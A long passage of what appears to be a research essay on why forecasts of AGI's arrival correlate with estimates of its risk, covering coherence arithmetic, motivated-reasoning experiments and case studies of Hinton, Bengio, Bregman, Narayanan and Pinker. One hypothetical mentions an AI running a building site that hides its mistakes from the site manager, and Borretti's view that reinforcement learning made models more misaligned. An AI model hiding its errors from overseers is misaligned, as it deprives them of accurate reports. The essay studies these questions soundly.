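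Deferring to a specialist is usually sensible, and a reader who trusts someone about when AGI will arrive has some reason to trust the same person about its dangers. If one specialist expects AGI soon and fears it while another expects it late and doesn't, the readers who defer to them will show the same pattern. Counting each of these readers separately in a survey makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because fifty people who took both estimates from the same specialist amount to one opinion about AI.

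Trust can even link beliefs that have no logical connection. Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization*, simulated agents who each chose between two options, like doctors choosing between two pills. One pill was known to work half the time, and the other was slightly better, though the agents couldn't be sure of that. Each agent tried the pill that seemed better, shared the results and updated their beliefs by the rules of probability. When agents gave everyone's results equal weight, the group always ended up in agreement.

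Weatherall and O'Connor then gave the agents more than one such problem at a time and had them discount results from agents whose beliefs differed from their own. The group split into factions, and an agent's belief about one problem became a good predictor of its belief about another, unrelated problem. The agents were following a reasonable rule of thumb, that people who seem wrong about one thing are less reliable about others. They had no ideology and no wish for either pill to be better. Their mistrust generally made their beliefs less accurate.

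The simulation shows that a correlation can arise this way, but not that the one between capability views and risk views did. Joan might come to trust a group of engineers because they were right about the vendors, then adopt their view that AI is harmless. That would be honest, but choosing the engineers because she liked their view of AI would not be. Her survey answers would be the same in either case.

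Unfamiliarity with AI safety research could have a similar effect. The survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found it to be common among experts. A researcher who has never looked closely at either question may assume that the future will resemble the present, which gives a low F and a low c without motivated reasoning.

### Reasons for the opposite link

Some arguments imply that AGI would be safer if it came sooner. In 2023 OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* said that a slower takeoff would be easier to make safe because people would have time to adapt. The company added that many of its staff thought the safest combination was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds" (the passage is reproduced in the LessWrong post *Sam Altman Planning for AGI and beyond*). Their reason was the compute overhang, a stock of computing power that a new method could use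 at once. Scarce chips would keep AGI from growing suddenly, which it might do if it arrived after another twenty years of chip production.

*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* makes the same case. On this view, a year during the takeoff is worth more than a year before it because people can study the dangerous systems and correct mistakes as they appear. According to the post, the benefits of a longer wait could still outweigh this. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models both effects together. A laboratory that slows down has more computing power when it reaches each later level of capability than it would have had otherwise, but it can continue its safety research in the meantime.

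Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gives another reason to think the date matters less than it seems. Before AGI exists, safety researchers can study only its predecessors, and Bostrom expects them to make moderate progress. Once they can study AGI itself, he expects weeks or months of very rapid progress, then perhaps a year of fast progress before the easy gains run out. A short pause at that point could therefore lower the risk more than an equally long delay earlier. People who find this convincing would base c largely on whether they expect developers to pause, which they can judge without deciding when AGI will arrive.

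AI that arrives soon may also be easier to align with human values. Forethought notes that today's systems first learn from human writing, which gives them a detailed understanding of what people want. Later systems might instead learn from scratch by winning strategy games, and lack that understanding. AGI that arrives soon is more likely to resemble today's systems. Forethought calls this the most convincing argument that earlier AGI would be safer, but still thinks it quite likely that later AGI would be safer overall.

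Readers of the LessWrong post doubted that OpenAI's argument was sincere. One suspected a "post-hoc rationalization" of what its chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted to do anyway. Another pointed out that he had since tried to raise money to make AI chips, which would add to the computing power that OpenAI had argued was a danger. These readers suspected motivated reasoning in someone who expects AGI soon and has a business reason to want it soon, though the argument about chips could still be correct.

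Anyone who accepts these arguments should have a lower c for early AGI than for late AGI. If Joan put c at 20% and her neighbour put it at 10%, their risk estimates would be 2% and 9%, and the slope between them would be about 0.7. So coherent people could produce a slope above or below 1, depending on how they think timing affects safety. If Forethought's overall judgment is typical, the slope should be somewhat above 1.

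### When the forecast changes

Coherence also constrains how a person's estimates change over time. Suppose an AI system runs a building site for a year, and Joan responds by raising her probability of AGI by 2100 from 10% to 50%. If c stays at 10% and d at zero, her risk estimate must rise from 1% to 5%. If she still says 1% and d is still zero, c must have fallen to 2%, and she should have a reason for lowering it.

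Joan could have a good reason to lower c. If the system stopped whenever the site manager told it to, even when stopping spoiled its plans, she might take that as a sign that more capable systems would also obey. If it hid its mistakes from the manager, she should raise c. If she learned only that it was good at the job, she has little reason to change c. She should also be suspicious of a reason that occurs to her only after the old one has failed, since that is how reason replacement would seem to the person doing it.

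Joan's risk estimate would rise less than fivefold if she had put d at 0.5%. It would go from 1.45% to 5.25%, or 3.6 times. It would rise more than fivefold if she accepted McAleese's line and now expected AGI in about 2047 instead of 2062, because her conditional risk would rise to 25% and her risk estimate to 12.5%. A higher forecast usually brings the expected date closer, so people who think AGI would be safer if it came later should raise their risk estimates by more than the simple rule requires.

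The rule applies equally to people who are worried about AI. Someone who lowers their forecast for advanced AI from 50% to 10% but keeps their risk estimate at 5% has raised their conditional risk from 10% to 50%, and needs a reason for the increase.

### How little coherence rules out

Almost any forecast is coherent with almost any risk estimate, because c can vary. If d is zero, R only has to be no larger than F. Joan's 10% forecast is coherent with a risk estimate of 0.001% if her c is 0.01%, and with one of 9.9% if her c is 99%. If d can vary too, even a risk estimate larger than the forecast is coherent, since the catastrophe might come from weaker AI.

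It is easy to reproduce any expert's estimate of the risk of catastrophe by breaking the path to it into steps and choosing a probability for each. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) does this for well-known experts. For LeCun, whose estimate it gives as zero, the probabilities are 0.5, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, and the total is below 0.01%. The paper calls its figures "rough numerical guesses", and LeCun might give different ones.

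A sceptic who states only a forecast and a risk estimate has therefore said very little that could be incoherent. Contradictions become possible when they also state c and d. Someone who gives AGI a 50% chance, puts c at 10% and d at zero, and says the overall risk is 1% has made a mistake, because the answer should be 5%. They can still fix this by lowering c, but that is harder to do without an explanation if they wrote c down before the news about AI came in.

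## What motivated dismissal predicts

Someone who wants a low risk estimate can get one by lowering either the capability forecast, F, or the conditional risk, c. In two experiments that Kunda describes, people seem to have done the equivalent of both. Researchers gave students a test for a fictitious enzyme deficiency and told some of them that they had it. Those students rated the deficiency as less serious, and the test as less accurate, than the other students did. Calling the deficiency minor is like saying that AGI would be safe. Motivated dismissal is like doubting the test, because it lowers F by denying that AGI is coming.

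The experiments don't prove that people's wishes caused their doubts. As Kunda points out, students tend to assume that they are healthier than average, so they would doubt a test result to the contrary whatever they wished were true. Joan's forty years with vendors give her a similar honest reason to doubt a forecast of AGI.

### How a wish could lower a forecast

Kunda suggests that a wish may only determine which question people ask themselves. Ordinary habits of thought can then bias the answer, because people testing an idea tend to look for cases that fit it. Sanitioso, one of Kunda's collaborators, found that people asked whether they were extraverted remembered more examples of their own extraversion than people asked whether they were introverted. In the history where her grandson's question upsets her, Joan asks herself whether AGI is still a long way off, and she thinks of the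 vendors. If she had asked whether AGI might be close, she might have remembered the surveying software that replaced two of her colleagues.

She then needs a rule for turning memories into a forecast. Suppose she reads that an AI system has run a building site for a year. She could count this as one success against forty years of failed promises, or as the latest point on a rising trend. Either would be reasonable. Ginossar and Trope gave people a puzzle in which a witness says that the cab in a hit-and-run accident was green. People usually ignore the information about how common green cabs are. When asked to answer as the green cab company's lawyer, they used that information, and gave much lower estimates of the chance that the cab was green if green cabs were rare. Kunda allows that the "lawyers" may simply have thought harder.

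Joan can also look for faults in the evidence. Sherman and Kunda had people read about a study of caffeine and a serious disease. Heavy caffeine consumers who read that caffeine made the disease worse found the study less convincing than people with nothing to fear from that result, and they listed fewer strengths in its methods. Joan might ask whether the system's makers picked an easy site, and who was correcting its mistakes. These are good questions, but she would show bias if she didn't also ask them about a system that had failed.

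If Joan can't dismiss the achievement in any of these ways, she can still decide that it was never very impressive. Klein and Kunda showed people a man getting a perfect score in a history quiz. Those who expected to play against him rated his ability lower than those who expected to be his partner did. The expected opponents also thought that the average student was better at the quiz and that luck played a bigger part in it. Joan could similarly conclude that running a site was never as hard as the foremen claimed.

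But the future opponents still rated the man as better than average, and the worried caffeine drinkers still rated the stronger parts of the study higher than the weaker parts. A motivated Joan would therefore be more impressed by a year on a difficult site than by a week on an easy one. So experiments have to test for asymmetric updating, meaning a stronger response to welcome evidence than to unwelcome evidence, and not just whether she responds to evidence at all.

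Urging Joan to be objective probably wouldn't help. Kunda cites research in which telling people to be objective didn't stop them from judging unwelcome studies more harshly. The bias disappeared when researchers instead asked people how they would have judged the same study if it had found the opposite.

### Reasons to want a low estimate

Turing (1950) suggested one motive when he described an objection to thinking machines that he called "Heads in the Sand". The consequences "would be too dreadful", so people hope and believe that machines cannot think. Turing offered consolation instead of refuting this objection. He thought that few people would express it so openly, but that it affected most who considered the matter. He expected it to be strong among intellectuals, because they value the power of thinking more than others do and tend to base their belief in human superiority on it.

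The fear that AI will surpass humans is different from the fear that it will kill them. Someone who minds being surpassed would want AGI to be impossible even if it were perfectly safe, so good news about safety would not remove their motive for doubting AI capability.

Turing also explained how someone could come to the same doubt without wanting it to be true. A person sees thousands of machines in a lifetime, each made for one narrow purpose and useless for others, and naturally concludes that all machines must be like that. Turing thought this a poor basis for generalising about machines. It closely resembles the history in which Joan learns to doubt AGI from vendors. Turing also noticed that people who had said a machine couldn't do something were seldom impressed by an explanation of how it could, and tended to think the method, whatever it was, "rather base".

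In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell makes a similar charge against AI researchers. Some had begun to say that human-level AI might be impossible, although their field had long aimed to build it. Russell suspected that they wanted to avoid an uncomfortable question about their own work and were uniting against what looked like an attack on AI. Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, has described such motives in himself.

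A threatened career explains a low risk estimate better than it explains a low capability forecast. A researcher who says AGI is impossible defends the field against one criticism by giving up its most ambitious goal. Saying that AGI is close and will be safe would protect the research and probably attract more money. A company that sells AI also wants its customers to think the product is powerful and harmless, and has little to gain from persuading them that progress is about to stop. Even Joan's technology shares would probably be worth more if safe AGI were on its way, so they give her a reason to want the risk to be low but a poor reason to reach that conclusion by doubting AGI.

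Group loyalty could push people toward doubt about AGI or away from it. Engineers may see such doubt as good sense, while people who work on AI safety may see it as complacency, and members of either group could lose friends by disagreeing with the rest.

### Disliking the remedy

People may also deny a problem because they dislike the proposed solutions. The psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay call this "solution aversion", and Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014) describes their experiments. In one of them, Republicans and Democrats read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century, then evaluated a policy to address the warming. When the policy was a carbon tax or some other regulation, 22% of Republicans said they believed temperatures would rise at least that much. When it relied on the free market, for example through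 new green technology, 55% did. The policy made no difference to Democrats' answers.

Campbell and Kay found a similar effect on the left. When the proposed answer to violent home break-ins was looser gun laws, people who favoured gun control were more likely to play down how often such break-ins happen.

The climate experiment is well designed because every participant read the same claim about warming. The usefulness of the policy can't easily explain the result either, since Republicans who expected a free-market policy to work should, if anything, have predicted less warming when they read about it. But participants may have inferred from the policy who was making the claim. A Republican who distrusts supporters of carbon taxes could assume that they wrote the statement and discount it. The same rule of thumb split the simulated agents into factions in Weatherall and O'Connor's study.

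The effect is also probably smaller than it looks. The three experiments had between 120 and 188 participants each. If the climate experiment had 188 and half were Republicans, each percentage came from about 47 people, and the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 50 points. Larger studies of climate messages have found much smaller effects. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026), in which Campbell and Kay both took part, tested ten messages on 13,544 Americans. Six of them changed several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, with little difference between the parties. A 33-point effect in one party and none in the other would be very different from these results.

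No experiment on AI seems to have varied the remedy and then measured belief in the risk. Researchers who study opinion about AI usually look for the reverse effect. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), based on a survey of 1,099 people in the United States, uses perceived risk to predict support for slowing AI development and banning some advanced systems. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes an experiment, but participants say whether they see AI as an opportunity or a risk before it begins, so the experiment can't affect their answers.

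*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) reports that 59.8% of people who thought current regulation was not strict enough were strongly concerned about AI becoming uncontrollable, compared with 28.7% of those who thought the regulation appropriate. People who dislike regulation may be playing down the danger, as solution aversion would predict. But people who see less danger also have less reason to want stricter rules, which would produce the same gap.

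A better test would give everyone the same evidence about AI progress. Half would read that experts propose an international ban on training larger models, and half that they propose public funding for safety research. Both groups would then estimate how likely AGI would be by 2100 if governments adopted neither policy, since an effective ban would itself delay AGI. If people who dislike regulation gave lower forecasts after reading about the ban, that would be good evidence of solution aversion.

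### Motives for expecting and fearing AGI

Motivated reasoning doesn't always lead to comfort. When some participants in Sherman and Kunda's experiment read that caffeine slowed the disease, those who consumed little of it were the ones reluctant to believe it. Someone who has left a good career to work on AI safety may be just as reluctant to believe that AGI is a century away. Their salary may depend on donors who think the danger is close, most of their friends may work on the same problem, and they may enjoy being among the few who saw the danger early.

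Such a person could use all of Joan's methods. They would remember the times when AI surprised the sceptics and forget the products that never worked. They would give more weight to the rising trend than to the record of failed promises. When a new model did badly on a test, they would look for flaws in the test.

People with a motive to worry about AI would also strengthen the correlation between capability views and risk views, because they would give high estimates of both. So even proof that motives caused part of the correlation wouldn't show whether the motivated people were the doubters, the worried people, or some of each.

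### A general attitude

People can also give matching answers without wanting a particular conclusion to be true. *Against a General Factor of Doom* (Heninger, 2022) begins with a survey of climate experts. Those who expected severe damage from climate change and had little faith in current efforts to limit it were more opposed than their colleagues to geoengineering, which includes deliberately cooling the planet. Heninger had expected them to be more open to it. One possible explanation was that each expert had an overall sense of how bad climate change would be and answered every question from that. Heninger called this a "general factor of doom". This general attitude differs from a motive because a gloomy person may badly want to be wrong.

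Readers of Heninger on the forum LessWrong explained the climate survey in other ways. One suggested that the experts already favoured cutting emissions, and that geoengineering competed with that solution. Another, Lao Mein, suspected that many climate researchers use the catastrophe to shape policy, so a cheap way of reducing the damage would weaken their case. Lao Mein labelled this comment "~30% sophistry" and thought that AI safety researchers were different, because they weren't trying to stop research into other ways of making AI safe. A sceptic about AI might not accept that distinction. The survey result therefore has at least three explanations, and only one of them is a general attitude.

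Heninger proposed testing for a general attitude by asking questions that concern the same danger but have no obvious connection to each other. Climate experts could be asked how much 1°C of warming would weaken the Asian monsoon, and how much carbon dioxide the United States will emit in 2040. For AI, Heninger listed nine questions, including how soon AGI will arrive, how hard it is to teach values to an AI, and how hard it is to design good rules for AI research. If the answers to all nine were correlated, people would probably be drawing on an overall sense of doom. Heninger admitted to having no good evidence that they were, only a "vague impression".

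Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, replied that some of these answers should be strongly correlated, because early arrival and rapid improvement both leave less time to make AGI safe. He was surprised that people's views weren't more correlated.

Richard Korzekwa, another commenter, looked for beliefs that this reasoning wouldn't connect. Someone might think that current research will stumble into AGI with little warning, and that one belief would justify pessimism about timing, safety and international cooperation. It would not explain why the same people also tend to think that:

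- early accidents will do nothing to change how people behave;
- somebody will pour resources into AGI however hard others try to prevent it;
- narrower AI systems hardly matter;
- computing power will keep getting cheaper at about the usual rate.

Kokotajlo largely agreed that these four should be only mildly correlated with views about timing and the speed of improvement, and that someone should measure how closely they go together in practice. A strong correlation would be evidence of a general attitude but not proof, since another shared premise could connect them. Korzekwa himself suggested one, that people find it hard to make anything do what they want, whether an AI, an institution or a civilisation.

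Heninger checked three pairs of questions in AI Impacts' 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, and none of the pairs looked correlated. One pair was close to this report's comparison of views on AI capability and risk: the probability of high-level machine intelligence within ten years, and the probability that humans lose control of it and go extinct. Heninger couldn't tell whether the researchers had thought about each question in detail or had no settled view. A quick look at a few pairs can easily miss a modest correlation, but this is some evidence that machine learning researchers don't base all their answers on a general sense of doom.

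Heninger also suggested checking whether people who are gloomy about one field are gloomy about others. The cultural theory of risk gives a reason to expect this, because it holds that people's fears of different hazards reflect a wider view of the world and so go together. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) draws on that theory to propose that attitudes to AI should vary with worries about speeding and drunk driving. If Joan is calm about AI, dangerous drivers and rising seas, she may just be a calm person. A motive becomes more likely if she is calm only about AI, the field her daughter works in.

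### Liking and disliking AI

A feeling about AI itself could have the opposite effect from a feeling about the future. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) argued that people judge a technology's risks and benefits partly by how much they like it, so people who like it see large benefits and small risks. In reality, risks and benefits should, if anything, rise together, because people ban things that are dangerous and useless.

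In the first experiment, 54 students rated the risks and benefits of 23 items such as cars, pesticides and cellular phones. Half had about five seconds for each rating, to make careful thought harder. For a typical item, the correlation between perceived risk and benefit was −0.37 for the hurried students and −0.12 for the others, which suggests the link comes more from quick impressions than from analysis.

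Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second experiment from that paper with 1,552 people. Participants rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read about either the risks or the benefits, and rated all three again. Those who read that the risks were high lowered their ratings of the benefits, and those who read that the benefits were high lowered their ratings of the risks. Reading that the benefits were low did not change the perceived risks. Efendic and colleagues add that neither experiment shows that feelings cause the link between perceived risks and benefits.

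Opinions about AI follow the same pattern. According to *Understanding support for AI regulation*, 67.9% of people who strongly agreed that AI will make life easier saw it mainly as an opportunity, and 14.6% mainly as a risk.

AI could be extremely capable and do nobody any good, but people may readily infer how capable it is from how useful they think it is. If they do, those who like AI will expect a lot from it and fear little, while those who dislike it will call it both useless and dangerous. Capability forecasts would then correlate negatively with risk estimates. A wish for a pleasant future could have the same effect. Kunda cites an experiment by McGuire in which people who became convinced that an event was likely also came to see it as more desirable.

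So liking or disliking AI can't explain why people who doubt AGI tend to worry less. Such feelings would weaken that link, and could reverse it among people who rely on them heavily. The result from Efendic and colleagues suggests that the reversal would be limited, because hearing that AI is not much use may not make people more afraid of it.

### Where the predictions differ

Motivated dismissal works backwards, from a risk estimate to a forecast. Suppose R* is the highest risk estimate that a person can comfortably accept, and that they see no danger from AI short of AGI. Their forecast then has a ceiling:

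F ≤ R* / c

If the highest risk Joan can accept is 1% and she puts c at 10%, her forecast can't be higher than 10%. Now suppose she reads a convincing argument that AGI would be much harder to control than she thought, and raises c to 50%. The argument has no bearing on when AGI will arrive. If she reasons honestly, she keeps her forecast at 10% and raises her risk estimate to 5%. If she is determined to keep her risk estimate at 1%, she has to lower her forecast to 2%. She wouldn't do the division, but she would feel a new need to believe that AGI is far away.

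Good news about safety should have the opposite effect. If a new control method convinced Joan that c was only 1%, her forecast, if honest, would stay at 10% and her risk estimate would fall to 0.1%. If she had doubted AGI for comfort, she would no longer need to, and her forecast might rise. Kunda describes a similar effect in which people who have done something that makes them feel foolish often change their attitudes to justify it, but not if the experimenter gives them another way to feel good about themselves. This test would not detect doubt driven by Turing's dread of being outclassed, because safe AGI would still outclass people.

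The ceiling also changes the slope between forecasts and risk estimates. Among coherent people, the slope should be about 1 or somewhat more. If everyone in a group had the same R* and lowered their forecasts just enough to stay under it, they would all give the same risk estimate, and the slope would be zero. Low forecasts would therefore go with low risk estimates only when a survey combined these motivated doubters with people who didn't share their wish.

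The predictions differ again if Joan answers from a general attitude that AI is harmless. An alarming argument about control should then weaken that attitude and raise both her capability forecast and her risk estimate.

| Event | Coherent belief | Motivated dismissal | General attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joan learns that AGI would be more dangerous than she thought | Her forecast stays the same | Her forecast falls | Her forecast rises |
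| Strong evidence raises her forecast | Her risk estimate rises in proportion, unless she learns something about safety | She finds a new reason for a low risk estimate | Her answers depend on whether the evidence makes AI feel more threatening |
| Her daughter leaves the AI company | Her forecast stays the same | Her forecast may rise | Her forecast stays the same |
| She forecasts two abilities that she thinks equally difficult, one harmless and one dangerous | She gives both the same probability | She gives the dangerous ability a lower probability | She gives the dangerous ability a lower probability |

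The predictions in the table assume that Joan learns only the stated content of an argument. An argument about control might also give her evidence that AI is more capable than she had realised, in which case an honest forecast should rise.

The wording of survey questions could matter too. Kunda discusses experiments in which people's wishes seem to have changed how they described a probability, but not the percentage they gave. Someone who gives AGI a 10% chance might call it "remote" if the subject frightens them and "quite possible" if it doesn't. Asking people whether AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about" could therefore reveal a motive that asking for percentages would miss.

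### The trouble with unmeasured motives

A critic who wants to find a motive can always find one, but an explanation that fits every possible outcome gains no support from any of them. If Joan had no shares and no daughter in the industry, the critic could say that she dreads the end of human superiority. If strong evidence changed her mind, the critic could say that wishful thinking has limits, and if it didn't, that her wish was very strong.

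Kunda addressed this problem by identifying who should have a motive before looking at the results. In another of her caffeine studies, people read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Men showed no such difference, and they presumably had the same beliefs about caffeine but nothing to fear from the article. Even among women, the difference appeared only when the article described the danger as serious.

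Random assignment is even more reliable, because it can give a motive to people who have no other reason to hold the belief. Klein and Kunda randomly assigned people to be the quiz player's partner or opponent, so earlier opinions can't explain why the two groups rated him differently. Researchers can't randomly assign people to careers in AI, but they can randomly vary which remedy people read about, or how dangerous an argument makes AGI seem.

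Critics of AI sceptics could state their predictions in advance. If researchers doubt AGI to protect their careers, those whose work a new law would restrict should doubt it more than equally well-informed colleagues who are about to retire. If the two groups gave the same forecasts, critics would have to drop the explanation, or at least stop applying it to researchers in general.

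## Which belief came first

If Joan doubted AGI before anyone told her it might be dangerous, she can't have adopted the doubt to avoid worrying about the danger. So the order in which she formed the two beliefs should be a clue to whether she reasoned from capability to risk or backwards from the risk estimate she wanted.

A doubt that came first is much stronger evidence of honesty than a doubt that came later is of motivated reasoning. Suppose that 40 of every 100 honest doubters had their doubts before they met the argument about catastrophe, and that the other 60 hadn't thought about AGI until they met it. Of every 100 motivated doubters, perhaps 95 appear to have doubted only afterwards, and the other five look like early doubters because of errors in the record. With these invented figures, an observer who starts at even odds should become 89% confident that Joan is honest on learning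 that her doubt came first. If her doubt came later, the observer's confidence should fall only to 39%.

Doubting AI capability only after hearing about the risk is weak evidence of motivated reasoning, because an alarming claim is a good reason to examine its premises. A homeowner who hears that her boiler could explode may read its safety certificate for the first time and honestly conclude that it won't. Most people likewise have no reason to estimate when AGI will arrive until someone tells them that it could kill them.

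Starting from the conclusion can be honest. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2022) calls this "February 2020 mode", after the month before Covid shut down much of the world. People in this mode see that a trend leads to an absurd conclusion, so they look for the mistake in the argument. Aaronson thinks outsiders often do better this way, and gives the Y2K computer bug and the many outbreaks that die out as examples. Joan could reason like this without wanting comfort if she based her low risk estimate on the poor record of past predictions of doom and was willing to conclude that the argument had no mistake.

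Early doubt is also imperfect evidence, because people may keep a belief for a different reason than the one that led them to it. Joan may have learned from the vendors that AGI was far off, but hold that view now because her daughter works at an AI company. It is also hard to say when she first encountered the idea of dangerous AI, since she probably saw *The Terminator* decades before her grandson asked his question.

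People also apply the test of which belief came first to those who worry about AI risk. Alexander used it to defend the leaders of AI companies, but early alarm can also look like a bias. In *Where I stand on RSI*, Lambert (2026) writes that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were already very anxious a year earlier. He suspects this made them overreact to recent evidence.

### What changed when people became alarmed

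When someone who was calm about AI becomes alarmed, they may have changed their forecast of AI capability, their estimate of the risk if AI becomes highly capable, or both. Which of these changed is evidence about why they had been calm.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, was already pessimistic about advanced AI when he thought it was decades away. In 2015 *The New Yorker* reported that he didn't expect AGI before 2070. He expected political systems to use it to terrorise people, and said that less intelligent things had a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. When he left Google in May 2023, he told *The New York Times* that he used to think AI smarter than people was at least 30 to 50 years away, but no longer did.

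The main change was therefore in Hinton's capability forecast. He seems to have already thought that the risk from AGI would be high if it were built, which makes it hard to argue that he doubted AGI in order to feel safe. He may instead have doubted it so that he could keep doing his research. When the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked him in 2015 why he continued, he answered that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet". Believing that AGI was distant would have made it easier to carry on.

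Hinton's later risk estimates are harder to interpret. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes him putting the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the next 20 years at 10% and, in April 2024, putting the "existential threat" at more than 50%. The second figure has no deadline and may cover more than extinction. Neither comes with a capability forecast, so we can't tell from them whether his estimate of the conditional risk has changed since 2015.

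Bengio, who like Hinton signed the 2023 statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, also brought his forecast forward after ChatGPT appeared. In an August 2023 essay on the psychology of confronting catastrophic risk, he wrote that researchers find it painful to think their own work could be so destructive, and that people naturally push such thoughts away or take comfort in reassuring arguments. Both explanations seem to apply to him. New evidence about capability moved him, but he had known the arguments about risk for years, and a wish not to believe them may have delayed the change. His account of his earlier views needs some caution, though, because he now believes the danger is real and has to explain why he missed it. Bias is a natural explanation even if his old forecast was reasonable.

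In *The Education of a Doomer*, the blogger Borretti (2026) describes becoming alarmed by a different route. He was an optimist who already took AGI seriously and assumed there would still be work for him after it arrived. He hoped making AI safe would be an ordinary engineering problem, partly because early chatbots understood human morality well. He now thinks that reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success, has made them more capable and more misaligned. He also used to assume that people would want to stay in control, but now expects us to hand power to AIs willingly because they will do a better job.

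Borretti's estimate of conditional risk rose on all these points. His beliefs about capability came before his alarm, which is the order that coherent inference predicts, but a higher forecast doesn't seem to have caused the alarm. He describes his thinking about control as changing gradually, through small pieces of evidence that included newspaper articles written by AI and people who treat ChatGPT as an oracle. So even when the beliefs form in the predicted order, the second may have a different source.

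The historian Rutger Bregman seems to have changed his mind about both AI's capability and its risk. In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, Bregman (2026) recalls that for years he agreed with critics who called AI a con. When he met young researchers who had devoted their careers to the danger of rogue AI, he thought they were wasting their talent. Then AI began doing things the critics had ruled out, and he compared the two sides' predictions. An engineer had checked 26 predictions by the AI critic Ed Zitron and found all but one wrong. Daniel Kokotajlo, by contrast, had predicted in 2021 that by 2026 AI agents would browse the web and hundreds of millions of people would regularly talk to chatbots.

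Bregman had good reason to raise his capability forecast. His estimate of conditional risk seems to have risen because he trusted the people who had been right about capability. That trust is reasonable up to a point, but the successful predictions he describes are about what AI can do and how many people use it, so they are much weaker evidence about whether a superhuman AI would turn on its makers.

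All four men became more worried, which limits what we can learn from their stories about sceptics in general. Someone who doubted AGI for comfort, and found another reason not to worry when that doubt failed, would have no change of mind about the risk to write about.

### When the old reason fails

Reason replacement, as used here, is keeping a conclusion by supplying a new reason after the stated one has failed. Suppose Joan says for years that AI risk is low because no machine could run a building site. A machine then runs one, and she says the risk is low because construction firms will take decades to buy such machines. Her new reason may be good, but it is suspicious because she never mentioned it until the old one failed.

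Not every sceptic has had to find a new reason. Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, still makes the old argument about capability, which may be wrong. Newport argues that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine and that making today's language models bigger won't be nearly enough.

Others now accept that AI is improving fast but dispute what will follow. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, calls this "responsible AI scepticism". Williams is broadly sympathetic to it and doubts that AI will soon improve itself into a superintelligence that transforms the world within a few years. But Williams concedes that the sceptics' best arguments show, at most, that progress will be slower and less dramatic than the worried expect. None of these arguments is decisive, so sceptics must accept that the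 worried may be right, and Williams thinks that possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions. Because Williams has softened the conclusion as well, this isn't reason replacement.

Jerry Kaplan, who has worked on AI since the 1970s, comes closer to reason replacement. In an interview with Lehmann (2026), *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, he calls AI "very powerful" and the fear that it will wipe out humanity "complete and absolute nonsense". His case would count as reason replacement only if he used to dismiss the fear because AI was weak. His books from the 2010s could show whether he did.

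The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are an obvious target for the charge. In 2024 they published the book *AI Snake Oil*. In April 2025 the Knight First Amendment Institute published their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which compared AI to electricity and the internet. Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, remarks on how different the new label is, at least as rhetoric. By November 2026, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expected capabilities to "continue improving quickly", but thought that slow-moving people and organisations would set the pace of social change. A critic could call this a retreat from "AI doesn't work" to "AI works, but it will spread slowly".

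The charitable reading, which has good evidence behind it, is that they always had several independent reasons. Most of the scorn in the book was for software that is supposed to predict people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. The book also had a chapter on whether advanced AI is an existential threat, so a critic who suspects a retreat can check by comparing that chapter with the later essays. The April 2025 essay already argued that AI would take decades to transform the economy, because organisations adopt new technology slowly.

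Narayanan and Kapoor have also turned down support for their thesis. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025, they warned readers in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that anyone won over by the disappointment might have misunderstood the thesis. A sceptic looking for any reason to stay calm would have been less likely to write that.

Narayanan has also said what would count against the view. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 talk to machine learning researchers, he said the framework holds unless there is some discontinuity, for example from recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. In an undated online note, he sets aside the present weaknesses of AI agents because developers might soon overcome them. He argues that even if AI could do every well-defined task, people would still be needed for the work between tasks,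 which helps them stay in control. He adds that fully automated self-improvement could break that arrangement.

This makes it possible to set a fair test before the evidence arrives. Kapoor and colleagues report that AI agents can't yet do open-ended research, and that expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers the agents wrote. If agents start producing good research on their own, and a laboratory removes people from the process, Narayanan's statements imply that he should become more worried. If he instead found another reason to stay equally calm, that would look like reason replacement.

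### Checking Pinker's earlier texts

Steven Pinker is easier to check because he has written about the subject for so long. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) traces his scepticism to his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. In an extract from the book, published in Popular Science as *We're told to fear robots*, he doubted AI's capabilities, calling each existing system an "idiot savant" and the concept of AGI "barely coherent". The first of these doubts has held up poorly. Alexander points out that the AIs that are best at translating are now also the best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without specific training in those skills.

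But the same extract gives reasons that would apply even to superhuman AI:

- Being intelligent doesn't make a machine want to dominate anyone.
- A machine that did want to would need people to cooperate with it.
- People clever enough to build such a machine wouldn't give it control of the world without testing it.

Pinker had made the point about domination in a 2015 essay for the website Edge. He quoted the computer scientist Ramez Naam on the limits of self-improvement. Naam argued that an AI with a design for a better chip would still have to wait for factories to make it. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) is still sceptical about self-improvement.

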